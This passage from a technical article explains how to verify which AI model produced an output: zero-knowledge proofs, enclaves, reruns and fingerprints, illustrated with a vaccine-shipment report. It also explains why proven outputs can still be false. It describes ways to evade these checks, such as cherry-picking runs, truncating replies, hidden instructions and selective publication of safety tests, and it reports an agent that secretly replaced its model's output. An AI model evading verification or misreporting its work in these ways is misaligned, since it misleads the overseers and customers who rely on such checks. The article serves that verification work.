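The verifier picked positions 2 and 3 at random, so a wrong C would very probably have given a different number. For example, if the last entry had been 51, the number would have been 106.

To check the sum itself, the prover again draws lines through the entries. The line through 5 and 6 is 5 + t, and the line through 8 and 10 is 8 + 2t. The prover sends their product,

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t².

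The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks another random number, say t = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The only remaining check is that the values of the two lines at t = 4, which are 9 and 16, multiply to 144.

A prover defending the false 106 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18t + 2t². At t = 4 this gives 147, which doesn't match. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most 2/p.

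Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a longer sum takes more rounds. One of Sable's models multiplies rows of 5,120 numbers, which are padded to 8,192 and take 13 rounds. A proof needs hundreds of thousands of random numbers, and each one gives a false claim a chance to pass, so Sable draws them from a larger number system with about 2^124 elements.

At the end, the verifier needs two numbers. One, 16 in the example, is computed from the weights, and the prover shows that it matches C_W. The other, 9, comes from the layer's input, which is the output of earlier steps, so the 9 becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works backwards this way from the reply through every layer to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

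### Lookup tables for the other functions

A network also uses functions such as exponentials, which sums and products can't express exactly. The integer version replaces each function with a table that lists a rounded output for every permitted input. The prover must show that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table. Range checks can use the same method, with a table of the permitted values.

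Solberg uses an argument called LogUp for this. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 5 and 2. It commits to how often it used each row, here 2, 0 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random number Z, say 7, and checks that the two sides agree:

1/(7 − 2) + 1/(7 − 5) + 1/(7 − 2) = 2/(7 − 2) + 0/(7 − 3) + 1/(7 − 5) = 0.9.

If the prover had used 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain a fraction with denominator Z − 4. No choice of counts could then make the two sides equal, except at a few values of Z.

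The one exception is when the prover uses the forbidden value exactly p times. The fractions then add up to p/(Z − 4), which is zero modulo p, so the sum doesn't reveal the forgery. This is plausible for a language model, since a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times p. Solberg divides them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups, so that no value can occur p times in one group.

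### Removing the verifier's questions

So far the verifier has had to send random numbers during the proof. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover turns the proof into a single message by replacing these numbers with hashes of everything that came before, as in Gopalakrishna's enclave design. The prover can't choose r before fixing C, because changing C changes r.

The prover can, however, keep making small changes and hashing again until it gets a convenient r. A live verifier would notice thousands of failed attempts, but nobody sees the ones a prover makes on its own computer. The chance of success per attempt must therefore be extremely small. Solberg puts it at 2^−103 for Sable, counting a puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. By that figure, a prover that managed 2^60 attempts would have about a 2^−43 chance of succeeding, or one in nine trillion.

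### Costs from 2024 to 2026

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, computing a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years. Early results for language models came from zkLLM in 2024 and zkGPT in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove outputs of a much larger model.

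The table's figures come from Solberg, except for VerInf's time, which comes from Anthropic's technical report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The hardware differs, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Reported time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 2.6 |
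| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 s, number of tokens not stated | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 0.02 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 110 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 44 |

Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 16 billion. The work per token is therefore similar to that of zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter model, and comparing total parameters overstates the advance since zkLLM. Solberg's figures still imply that FlashProve needs about 54 times less time than zkLLM per token and parameter used. Some of that reduction comes from a newer GPU.

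Companies have made claims that are harder to assess. Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, wrote that it had solved a problem people thought impossible. Attestable's technical post describes its benchmarks as alpha results, measured on a single H100 GPU, and gives a limit of 16,000 tokens. Infobae reports that the system runs at 53 to 77 tokens per second, on a different model from FlashProve's, and that Attestable hasn't published its code. Without the code, outsiders can't repeat the measurement or check the proofs for errors. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, presents another system that covers a language model's whole computation.

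Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and published the code. Anthropic measured the performance figures itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 and a proof size of 18.78 megabytes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and the customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment.

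Producing the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed for the same text. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the comparison is with processing a prompt. Models read a prompt in one pass but write a reply one token at a time, which takes more GPU time per token. The ratio would be lower if it were measured against the total GPU time for a request with a long reply.

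Solberg's slowdown ratios depend heavily on the baseline. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running a more conventional version of the model on a faster engine. A 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices. A clinic could easily afford that for each shipment, but a chat service with millions of users might not.

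### What the FlashProve benchmark proved

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second in the main benchmark counts every token in each request's 1,024-token window, because the proof has to cover the network's computation on all of them. However, the proof checked only one token per window. According to Solberg, it showed that this token was the model's greedy choice after everything else in the window. The system handled 24 requests in 223 seconds, so it checked one chosen token about every nine seconds.

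A broker could exploit this if the clinic didn't look closely. The broker could write "The shipment stayed between 2 and 8 °C throughout" itself, include it in the model's window, and prove that the model's next token is a full stop. The proof would be valid even though the model generated only the full stop. Ticong warns that checking part of a reply doesn't authenticate the rest.

FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, and the researchers measured no difference in speed. This is plausible because the single pass through the network already produces scores at every position. But this mode uses a looser test, which lets tokens deviate from the model's first choice within set limits. If "throughout" and "except" both score highly after "between 2 and 8 °C", a reply that continues with either word could pass under generous limits, although only one leads to a true sentence.

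The broker could also cut a reply short, for example by deleting everything after "8 °C" in "The shipment stayed between 2 and 8 °C, except for one reading of 9.1 °C". Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept the remainder as a shorter reply. Sable's statement includes a stopping rule that requires a reply to finish with an end token or reach an agreed maximum length.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens in total. The shipment's 288 readings wouldn't fit, since they would take 1,152 tokens even at four tokens each. Forty-eight hourly averages would take only 192, so the carrier would have an innocent reason to send the model the averages, which hide the 9.1 °C reading.

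The clinic also needs to see the entire input. Providers often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before a customer's question. If the broker tells the model to ignore single high readings, the model may be following that instruction correctly when it writes "throughout". Under Sable's rules, the client must receive these instructions and reject any proof in which the start of the input is hidden.

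### The proved model and the model that usually answers

A proof about an integer model doesn't cover a reply that came from the floating-point original. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched the integer model's top-scoring token at every position. The researchers only scored these replies and didn't try to prove them.

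Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that, on two sets of test text, the integer model's greedy choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each position in a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, all 100 would match with probability 0.932^100, or about 0.1%. This estimate is rough, since some words are much easier to predict than others. But a mismatch is not a sign of fraud, because an honest provider could fail to prove a reply it had served normally.

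The simplest remedy is to serve the integer model. Solberg wrote software for this, and it ran as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model when handling one request at a time. Accuracy fell from the original model's 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Behaviour can change more than the scores indicate. The integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, opened 527 of its 1,319 answers to the mathematics problems in a conversational, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. It makes more sense to run safety tests on the integer version, because the commitment identifies that version and the original is a somewhat different model.

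The other approach is to leave the service as it is and prove that its calculations were approximately right. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a way to do this. The normal floating-point software runs and records its intermediate values. The prover then commits to the record, and hashing selects random blocks of it to check. For each block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output matches it to within the expected rounding error. Small differences can't build up over the whole network, because every check starts from recorded values.

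Each additional random check lowers the chance of missing bad work. If half of the work is bad, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2^−105, so even a prover that makes 2^64 attempts has less than a 2^−40 chance of success. By default, Song accepts a reply even if the provider did slightly less than half of the computation wrongly or replaced slightly less than half of the tokens. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of 6.6.

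Song argues that real cost-cutting changes much of the computation. A provider that uses a smaller model gets nearly every block wrong, so the checks would catch it. The argument works for customers who worry about paying for a better model than they receive. It doesn't help the clinic, because changing "except once" to "throughout" alters only a token or two, far below the limit. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model of just 0.6 billion parameters.

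### Keeping the weights secret

A provider with a commercially valuable model also needs the proofs to reveal nothing about its weights, which Sable doesn't offer. Each proof opens 153 small random parts of every column of encoded weights, and because the encoding is redundant, half of the parts are enough to recover the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, and recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

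FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Each commitment to the weights lasts for only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address.

### Errors that make a proof worthless

Everything above assumes that the proof system has no mistakes, and similar systems have had serious ones. In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, discovered that their proof program computed a hash but never required the prover to use the result, so anyone could have made a valid proof for money they had never deposited. The developers used the flaw to move the deposits to safety.

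The division by 8 shows how this can happen in a language model. Without the condition that q is at most 11, every honest proof still works, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. Someone has to try to cheat to discover that q = 18 works too. Solberg tested Sable with forgeries of this kind. Sable rejected one that wrapped around in a step that normalises the network's values, but accepted it after Solberg removed a single bound from the prover and the verifier. Another forgery would have changed every word that a small test model generated.

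Mistakes with Fiat–Shamir can be as damaging. If the programmer forgets to include C in the hash, the prover learns r before fixing C and can use the false row of 45 and 49. A 2023 survey by Dao, Miller, Wright and Grubbs found 36 implementations, across 12 proof systems, that left something out of the hash. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a common type of sumcheck-based proof can fail even when the hash includes everything. Their attack needs a program designed for the purpose, which contains the hash function itself, so it is a greater threat when the cheater can choose the program than when an independent registry has fixed a known model.

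Developers increasingly use proof assistants, which check mathematical arguments line by line. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that one of the company's protocols rested on about 30 pages of difficult mathematics that nobody outside the company had reviewed, more than it was comfortable releasing. The FlashProve team also used a proof assistant, Lean, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the model's weights. The team wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++.

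Those guarantees don't cover all of the software. Help Net Security describes three versions of FlashProve (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code), and the team doesn't promise that they all agree. The C++ verifier gave the same answers as the Lean one on every test proof, but testing can miss a forgery that nobody has thought of. For an important decision, the clinic could also run the slow verifier.

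Nobody has formally verified the prover's code. Most of the risk falls on the provider, since a faulty prover might fail to prove honest replies or leak the weights. The clinic faces less risk because a sound verifier rejects false proofs no matter what program made them.

### Choosing which run to publish

If the system has no errors and the proof covers every token of the reply, the provider has shown that it holds a valid record of the computation. Song stresses that such a proof doesn't show which machine did the work, and it need not show when. The proof also doesn't show how much computation the provider used.

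The proof also doesn't show how many other runs there were. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompt always give the same reply, but a carrier that writes the prompt can change the wording. It could ask for "a report on the temperature", then "a brief summary for the customer", and so on until the model leaves out the 9.1 °C reading, then publish only that reply with its proof. With sampling, the carrier doesn't have to change the prompt. If the model omits the high reading in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one of 20 runs omits it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

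Sable removes some of this freedom. The client sends a fresh random number with its request, and Sable hashes this number with the prompt, the commitment and the sampling rules. The hash determines all the random choices in the reply, so the server can't rerun the request to get a reply it prefers. The server could still look at the reply and refuse to send it, hoping the client tries again with another number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or commit to their numbers under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer.

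This doesn't help if the carrier runs the agent and writes the prompt, because each new wording produces new random choices. The clinic would have to set the prompt before the shipment leaves and accept only a proof for that prompt and the complete record.

A company could be just as selective with safety test results, running 1,000 questions and publishing proofs only for the 900 that its model answered well. If an evaluator commits to the full list of questions beforehand and demands a proof for each one, the missing 100 are as obvious as a gap in the logger's numbering. The evaluator also has to fix the model's commitment in advance. Otherwise the company could test several versions and publish only the best one's results.

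## Trusted hardware and repeat runs as substitutes for proofs

A FlashProve proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating the text it covers. A clinic that accepts weaker guarantees can get evidence about the computation with much less GPU time, from the hardware that ran the model or from a repeat run.

### How an enclave attests to a model's output

An enclave for a large language model must span a main processor and one or more GPUs. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave by encrypting its memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts its link to the main processor.

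Attestation takes place when the machine starts. The processor signs a hash of the software, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses the GPU's secret signing key into the chip at the factory, and no software can read it. The clinic, or a checking service it trusts, traces the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA and compares the hash and the report with approved versions. If everything matches, the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights.

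The weights are usually a separate file that the program loads later, so the processor's hash may not cover them. The approved program therefore has to hash the weights itself and reject any file whose hash doesn't match the approved one.

The start-up check also doesn't show where a particular reply came from. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator could attest to one model and answer requests with another. To prevent this, the program can create a signing key inside the enclave and include the public half in the attestation. It then signs each reply together with hashes of the prompt and the weights.

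Unlike most proof systems, an enclave can run the ordinary floating-point model. The signature also covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens.

### What confidential computing costs on GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured how much confidential computing slowed inference on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15%, and a 30-billion-parameter model slowed by 17.5%. Wang et al. report larger gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the lower, confidential speed.

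Reported performance losses on the newer Blackwell GPUs range from 1 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1.5% with a large model on four B200s and 3% on eight, but 30 to 40% with some standard software set-ups. NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on its B300. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13 to 27% on two Blackwell platforms, one of which, like NVIDIA's, used B300s.

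Software probably explains much of this spread. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, and Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay arises because the processor must encrypt every instruction it sends to the GPU. In a test program by Asad and Grunseid, each step of text generation sent 181 pieces of work to the GPU, and confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the work into one submission, confidential mode lengthened the step only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found, on NVIDIA's H200, that the penalty shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once or longer inputs.

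NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so the company and the two researchers have an interest in low figures. But even with a 27% loss, the same work takes only about 1.4 times the usual GPU time. None of these measurements tests whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume that it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off.

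### From signed readings to a signed sentence

For the vaccine shipment, one enclave could handle everything between the logger's record and the agent's sentence. The approved program would receive the 288 signed records and check the signatures, the hash chain, the counter values and the clinic's random number from dispatch. It would then put all the readings into a fixed prompt, run the model and compute

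σ = Sign(sk_E, (H(records), H(prompt), H(weights), reply)),

where H is a hash function and sk_E is the enclave's secret key. The clinic would check σ and the attestation for that key.

Checking the records adds almost no computing time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) reports about 33 microseconds per signature on an Apple M2 processor, so 288 signatures would take about 10 milliseconds. A zero-knowledge version would have to prove all those checks as well as the model's computation. The enclave is therefore the fastest way to cover the whole path, although the benchmarks above measured only the model's computation.

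This arrangement also covers the software between the record and the model, where hourly averages could otherwise replace the readings. Someone still has to review that software before approving it, because the attestation would be just as valid for a program that averages the readings. The enclave will also sign the model's sentence if the model receives all 288 readings and still writes "throughout".

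### Trusting the manufacturer and whoever holds the machine

With an enclave, the clinic relies on the manufacturers to design chips without serious flaws, certify only genuine ones and keep their keys secret. Anyone who stole a manufacturer's certifying key could make an ordinary laptop pass for an enclave. Someone who stole a single chip's key could sign reports about programs that never ran. The set-up described here involves both Intel and NVIDIA, so a failure at either company could allow false reports.

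The clinic also relies on whoever has physical custody of the server. In 2025, researchers with physical access to machines broke the guarantees of enclaves from several major manufacturers, as Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD also said its products are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix.

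Their position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers or a hacked operating system. But it doesn't help the clinic if the carrier keeps the server in its own office, because the carrier has a reason to cheat and the attestation doesn't show who can open the case. The clinic would need a machine run by someone with no stake in the shipment, such as a large cloud company, and separate evidence that the machine is there.

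### Running the model again

The simplest check is for the clinic, or an auditor it hires, to run the same model on the same input and compare the replies. This needs no special hardware, but it does require the model's weights, so it works best for models that anyone can download.

But two honest runs can differ, because a GPU's rounding can depend on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. Suppose the model has written "between 2 and 8 °C" and scores "throughout" at 14.02 and "except" at 14.01 for the next word. With a different batch size, rounding might put "except" ahead. The two reports would then contradict each other even though both runs were honest.

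*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are mostly not random. Ordinary software gave results identical to the last bit as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the format of the weights, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed weights, in which parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

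A provider can avoid the batch problem by using routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such set of routines from 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims that the routines it wrote for its V4 models have minimal overhead, so the slowdown may be shrinking.

Cankaya's alternative leaves the service as it is. The provider records one extra number at every step, the batch size, and the auditor recreates the same conditions. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading ones. It is also much slower than a GPU, so it suits spot checks.

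An exact rerun would expose a carrier that changed "except once" to "throughout" by hand. If the provider samples its tokens, the auditor also needs the random numbers the provider used. When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider could still cheat by trying several batch sizes and keeping the one that produces the sentence it prefers.

Yuan and colleagues describe a looser check for networks in which many computers claim to run the same model. Validators send all of them the same questions and look for a computer whose answers are unusually far from the others'. In a test with three models, the average distance between answers from different models was 32 to 65 times the largest spread within any one model. This check finds a computer that habitually runs the wrong model, provided most of the others are honest, but it doesn't show which model wrote the shipment report.

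### Activation fingerprints

A fingerprint is a small record of a model's intermediate values that an auditor can compare while allowing for rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes its fingerprint from the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Rounding affects small numbers the most, so the provider records only the largest ones.

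To save space, the provider stores a curve that passes through these values. Suppose the two largest are 7 at position 1 and 13 at position 4. The line 5 + 2x passes through both, so the provider stores only 5 and 2. The auditor runs the model, finds the largest values at positions 1 and 4, and checks that they are close to 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 and 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. A different model would usually have its largest values at other positions, where they wouldn't match the line.

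The real curves have many more points and use whole-number arithmetic. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the full lists would take 262 kilobytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The auditor can put the finished reply through the model in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

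The single pass also has a gap like the one in FlashProve's main benchmark, because a carrier could write its own sentence and still record a genuine fingerprint from the correct model. The auditor would have to check separately that the model was likely to choose those words. Ong and colleagues list sampling and 8-bit arithmetic among the method's limitations.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves to identify the model. In its tests, rounding changed the scores by a total of at most 10.91, while even a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. The user hides a few test tokens in the prompt and compares their scores with a list made in advance. This works only if the provider can't read the prompt, and the encryption that keeps it secret is slow.

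### Replaying an agent's work

Zhou applies reruns to chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. For every exchange, a log stores hashes of the input and output, the model's version and the random seed. Both sender and receiver sign the entry, so an agent can't later claim that it received something else. To check an agent, an auditor obtains the original input, checks it against the logged hash, reruns the declared model and compares the new output with the original.

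In a test with five agents, the certificate checks and logging added about 10 milliseconds to a job that took about 60 seconds, less than 0.02%. That figure excludes the rerun, which takes about as much computation as the original model call. In one trial, an agent with valid credentials secretly replaced its model's output, and the rerun exposed the replacement.

The comparison is less reliable for prose. Zhou's main measure is the share of positions at which the two texts have the same character. He tested nine models, each set to always choose its most likely token. Repeat runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average, but those of Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169, not far above the 0.114 average for texts from different models. He therefore suggests a pass mark of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose.

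Such a low mark would let a false report through. Suppose the model wrote "The shipment stayed between 2 and 8 °C except once" and the carrier changed the last two words to "throughout". The two sentences match at 40 of 50 positions, so the false one passes easily with a score of 0.80. Dropping "The" from the carrier's version and capitalising "Shipment" keeps the meaning but shifts every later character, so the edited sentence scores only 0.12 against the carrier's version. Zhou also uses measures based on shared words, but these can't reliably tell whether two sentences agree on the fact that matters.

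Replaying many requests gives a statistical guarantee about the model. If an agent passes 50 replays on randomly chosen requests, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would fail on no more than about 9% of similar requests. The shipment report could be among that 9%, so the clinic would want that report itself replayed.

Zhou also proves that if nobody can replay one agent's work, the check fails for every agent after it. Suppose the carrier's agent condenses the readings into averages and the broker's agent then writes the report. Replaying only the broker's agent shows that it handled the averages correctly, but not that the averages match the readings.

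### The four methods compared

None of these methods certifies that the output is true. In the table, reruns include Zhou's replays, and the cost of proofs is FlashProve's.

| Method | What it certifies | Whom or what the clinic trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The committed model, usually an integer version, gives this output for this input | The proof software and whoever published the commitment | 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time |
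| Enclave | An approved program ran this model on this input and produced this output | The manufacturers, their keys and whoever holds the machine | About 1 to 8% of throughput in well-tuned tests on Blackwell GPUs, and up to 40% in others |
| Rerun | The model gives the same output, or a similar one, under the recorded conditions | The auditor and the record of the input | Another run, plus up to about 20% of throughput if the provider uses fixed-order routines |
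| Activation fingerprint | The text went through this model, within a rounding tolerance | The auditor and the chosen tolerance | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a check up to 100 times faster than the original run |

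## Why a correctly proved output can still be false

Suppose the broker sends the clinic a proof of inference with its report. The proof covers every token, the clinic has seen the whole prompt, and an independent registry has published the commitment to the model. The clinic then knows which model wrote the report, but the report can still be false.

### What the proof leaves out

The broker has proved only that y = F(W, x), where, as before, x is the prompt, y is the reply, F is the model's program and W is its committed weights. The equation doesn't include the temperature of the vials, and it can hold even if the prompt doesn't support the reply.

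Suppose x contains all 288 signed readings, including the one of 9.1 °C, and the model has to continue the sentence "The shipment". To keep the example short, treat each possible continuation as a single token. The model gives "stayed within range" a score of 1.41 and "exceeded the range" a score of 1.00, with everything else far behind. It turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the first continuation gets

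e^1.41 / (e^1.41 + e^1.00) ≈ 0.6,

and the second gets about 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the likelier one, and the model reports that the shipment stayed within range.

The broker can prove this false sentence because completeness guarantees that an honest prover can prove whatever the model computed. If the broker notices the 9.1 °C and changes the reply to "exceeded the range", the model didn't compute the corrected sentence, so soundness prevents the broker from proving it, and the clinic's software would reject the true report even though it would accept the false one.

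If the model samples its tokens, it writes the false sentence in about 60% of runs and the true one in about 40%. The broker could rerun the model until it had produced both sentences, then prove each one. The clinic would then hold valid proofs of two contradictory sentences, both from the same model and readings.

Basu lists three objections to zero-knowledge proofs for AI agents: proving takes time, it needs special hardware, and a correctly proved output can still be false. Basu considers the third the most serious. Faster systems such as FlashProve have since weakened the objection about time, but they don't affect the third, because a faster proof establishes the same statement.

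### Why training on true text still produces errors

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training text is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

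Their main theorem compares writing statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let p(x) be the frequency of statement x in the kind of text the model learns from, and q(x) the probability that the model writes it. In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn according to p, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any model can be used as a judge by calling x valid when q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If J is the share of statements it misjudges, the probability that it writes an error is

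err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to J. A valid statement below the threshold adds half its frequency in the text to J. The model's total probability of writing statements below the threshold is within δ of their total frequency in the text. There are |V| valid statements, and the model writes each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total probability and errors make up the rest.

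For example, suppose a model has to name the birthday of a person whose birthday never appeared in training. It has no information, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, which sets the threshold at 1/364. Every date falls below that threshold, so the model classifies even the right date as an error. J is then 1/2 and δ is 0, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is 364/365, and both are about 99.7%.

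### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a model's error rate right after pretraining is roughly at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This builds on Alan Turing's estimate that if 20% of the examples collected so far have appeared only once, about 20% of the next examples will probably be new. The model has never seen the answers for those new examples, so it has to guess.

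The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With sr = 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, this comes to about 18.9% minus δ. With only ten thousand examples, the third term is already 0.90 and the bound is useless. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover prompts or replies such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) has since looked for the weakest conditions under which that earlier argument makes some hallucination unavoidable.

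The bound assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Relaxing the last two assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The most important assumption is that δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if a model writes above-threshold statements too often or too rarely, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would improve its training score.

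Post-training can change that, so the theorem doesn't apply to every finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ.

The share of facts seen once also does not explain some well-known errors. Most publications are mentioned in many places, yet models often invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature* in April 2026, acknowledges this and suggests that the cause may be that a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

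### Errors about facts in the prompt

The 9.1 °C reading is in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything, and the bound on rare facts doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this kind mainly to models that are poorly suited to the task.

Their simplest example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't correctly finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of" but the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that used only the last 100 temperature readings would have the same problem. Reading 170 would not be among them, so the model would give the same report whether that reading was 9.1 or 7.1 °C.

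Modern models can take in the whole prompt but may represent it badly. In 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

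Unusual prompts can also cause mistakes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which differs from the questions in most training text. A record with 287 good readings and a single bad one may be similarly unusual. If most shipping reports in the training text describe uneventful trips, "stayed within range" will be a likely phrase whatever the readings are.

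Giving the agent more documents or a search tool therefore doesn't remove this kind of error, because these supply missing facts, and the agent already had the reading it got wrong.

### How test scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this thoroughly, because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing factual errors.

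Suppose a test asks whether the shipment stayed in range, and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.6 points on average and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs three points, answering earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

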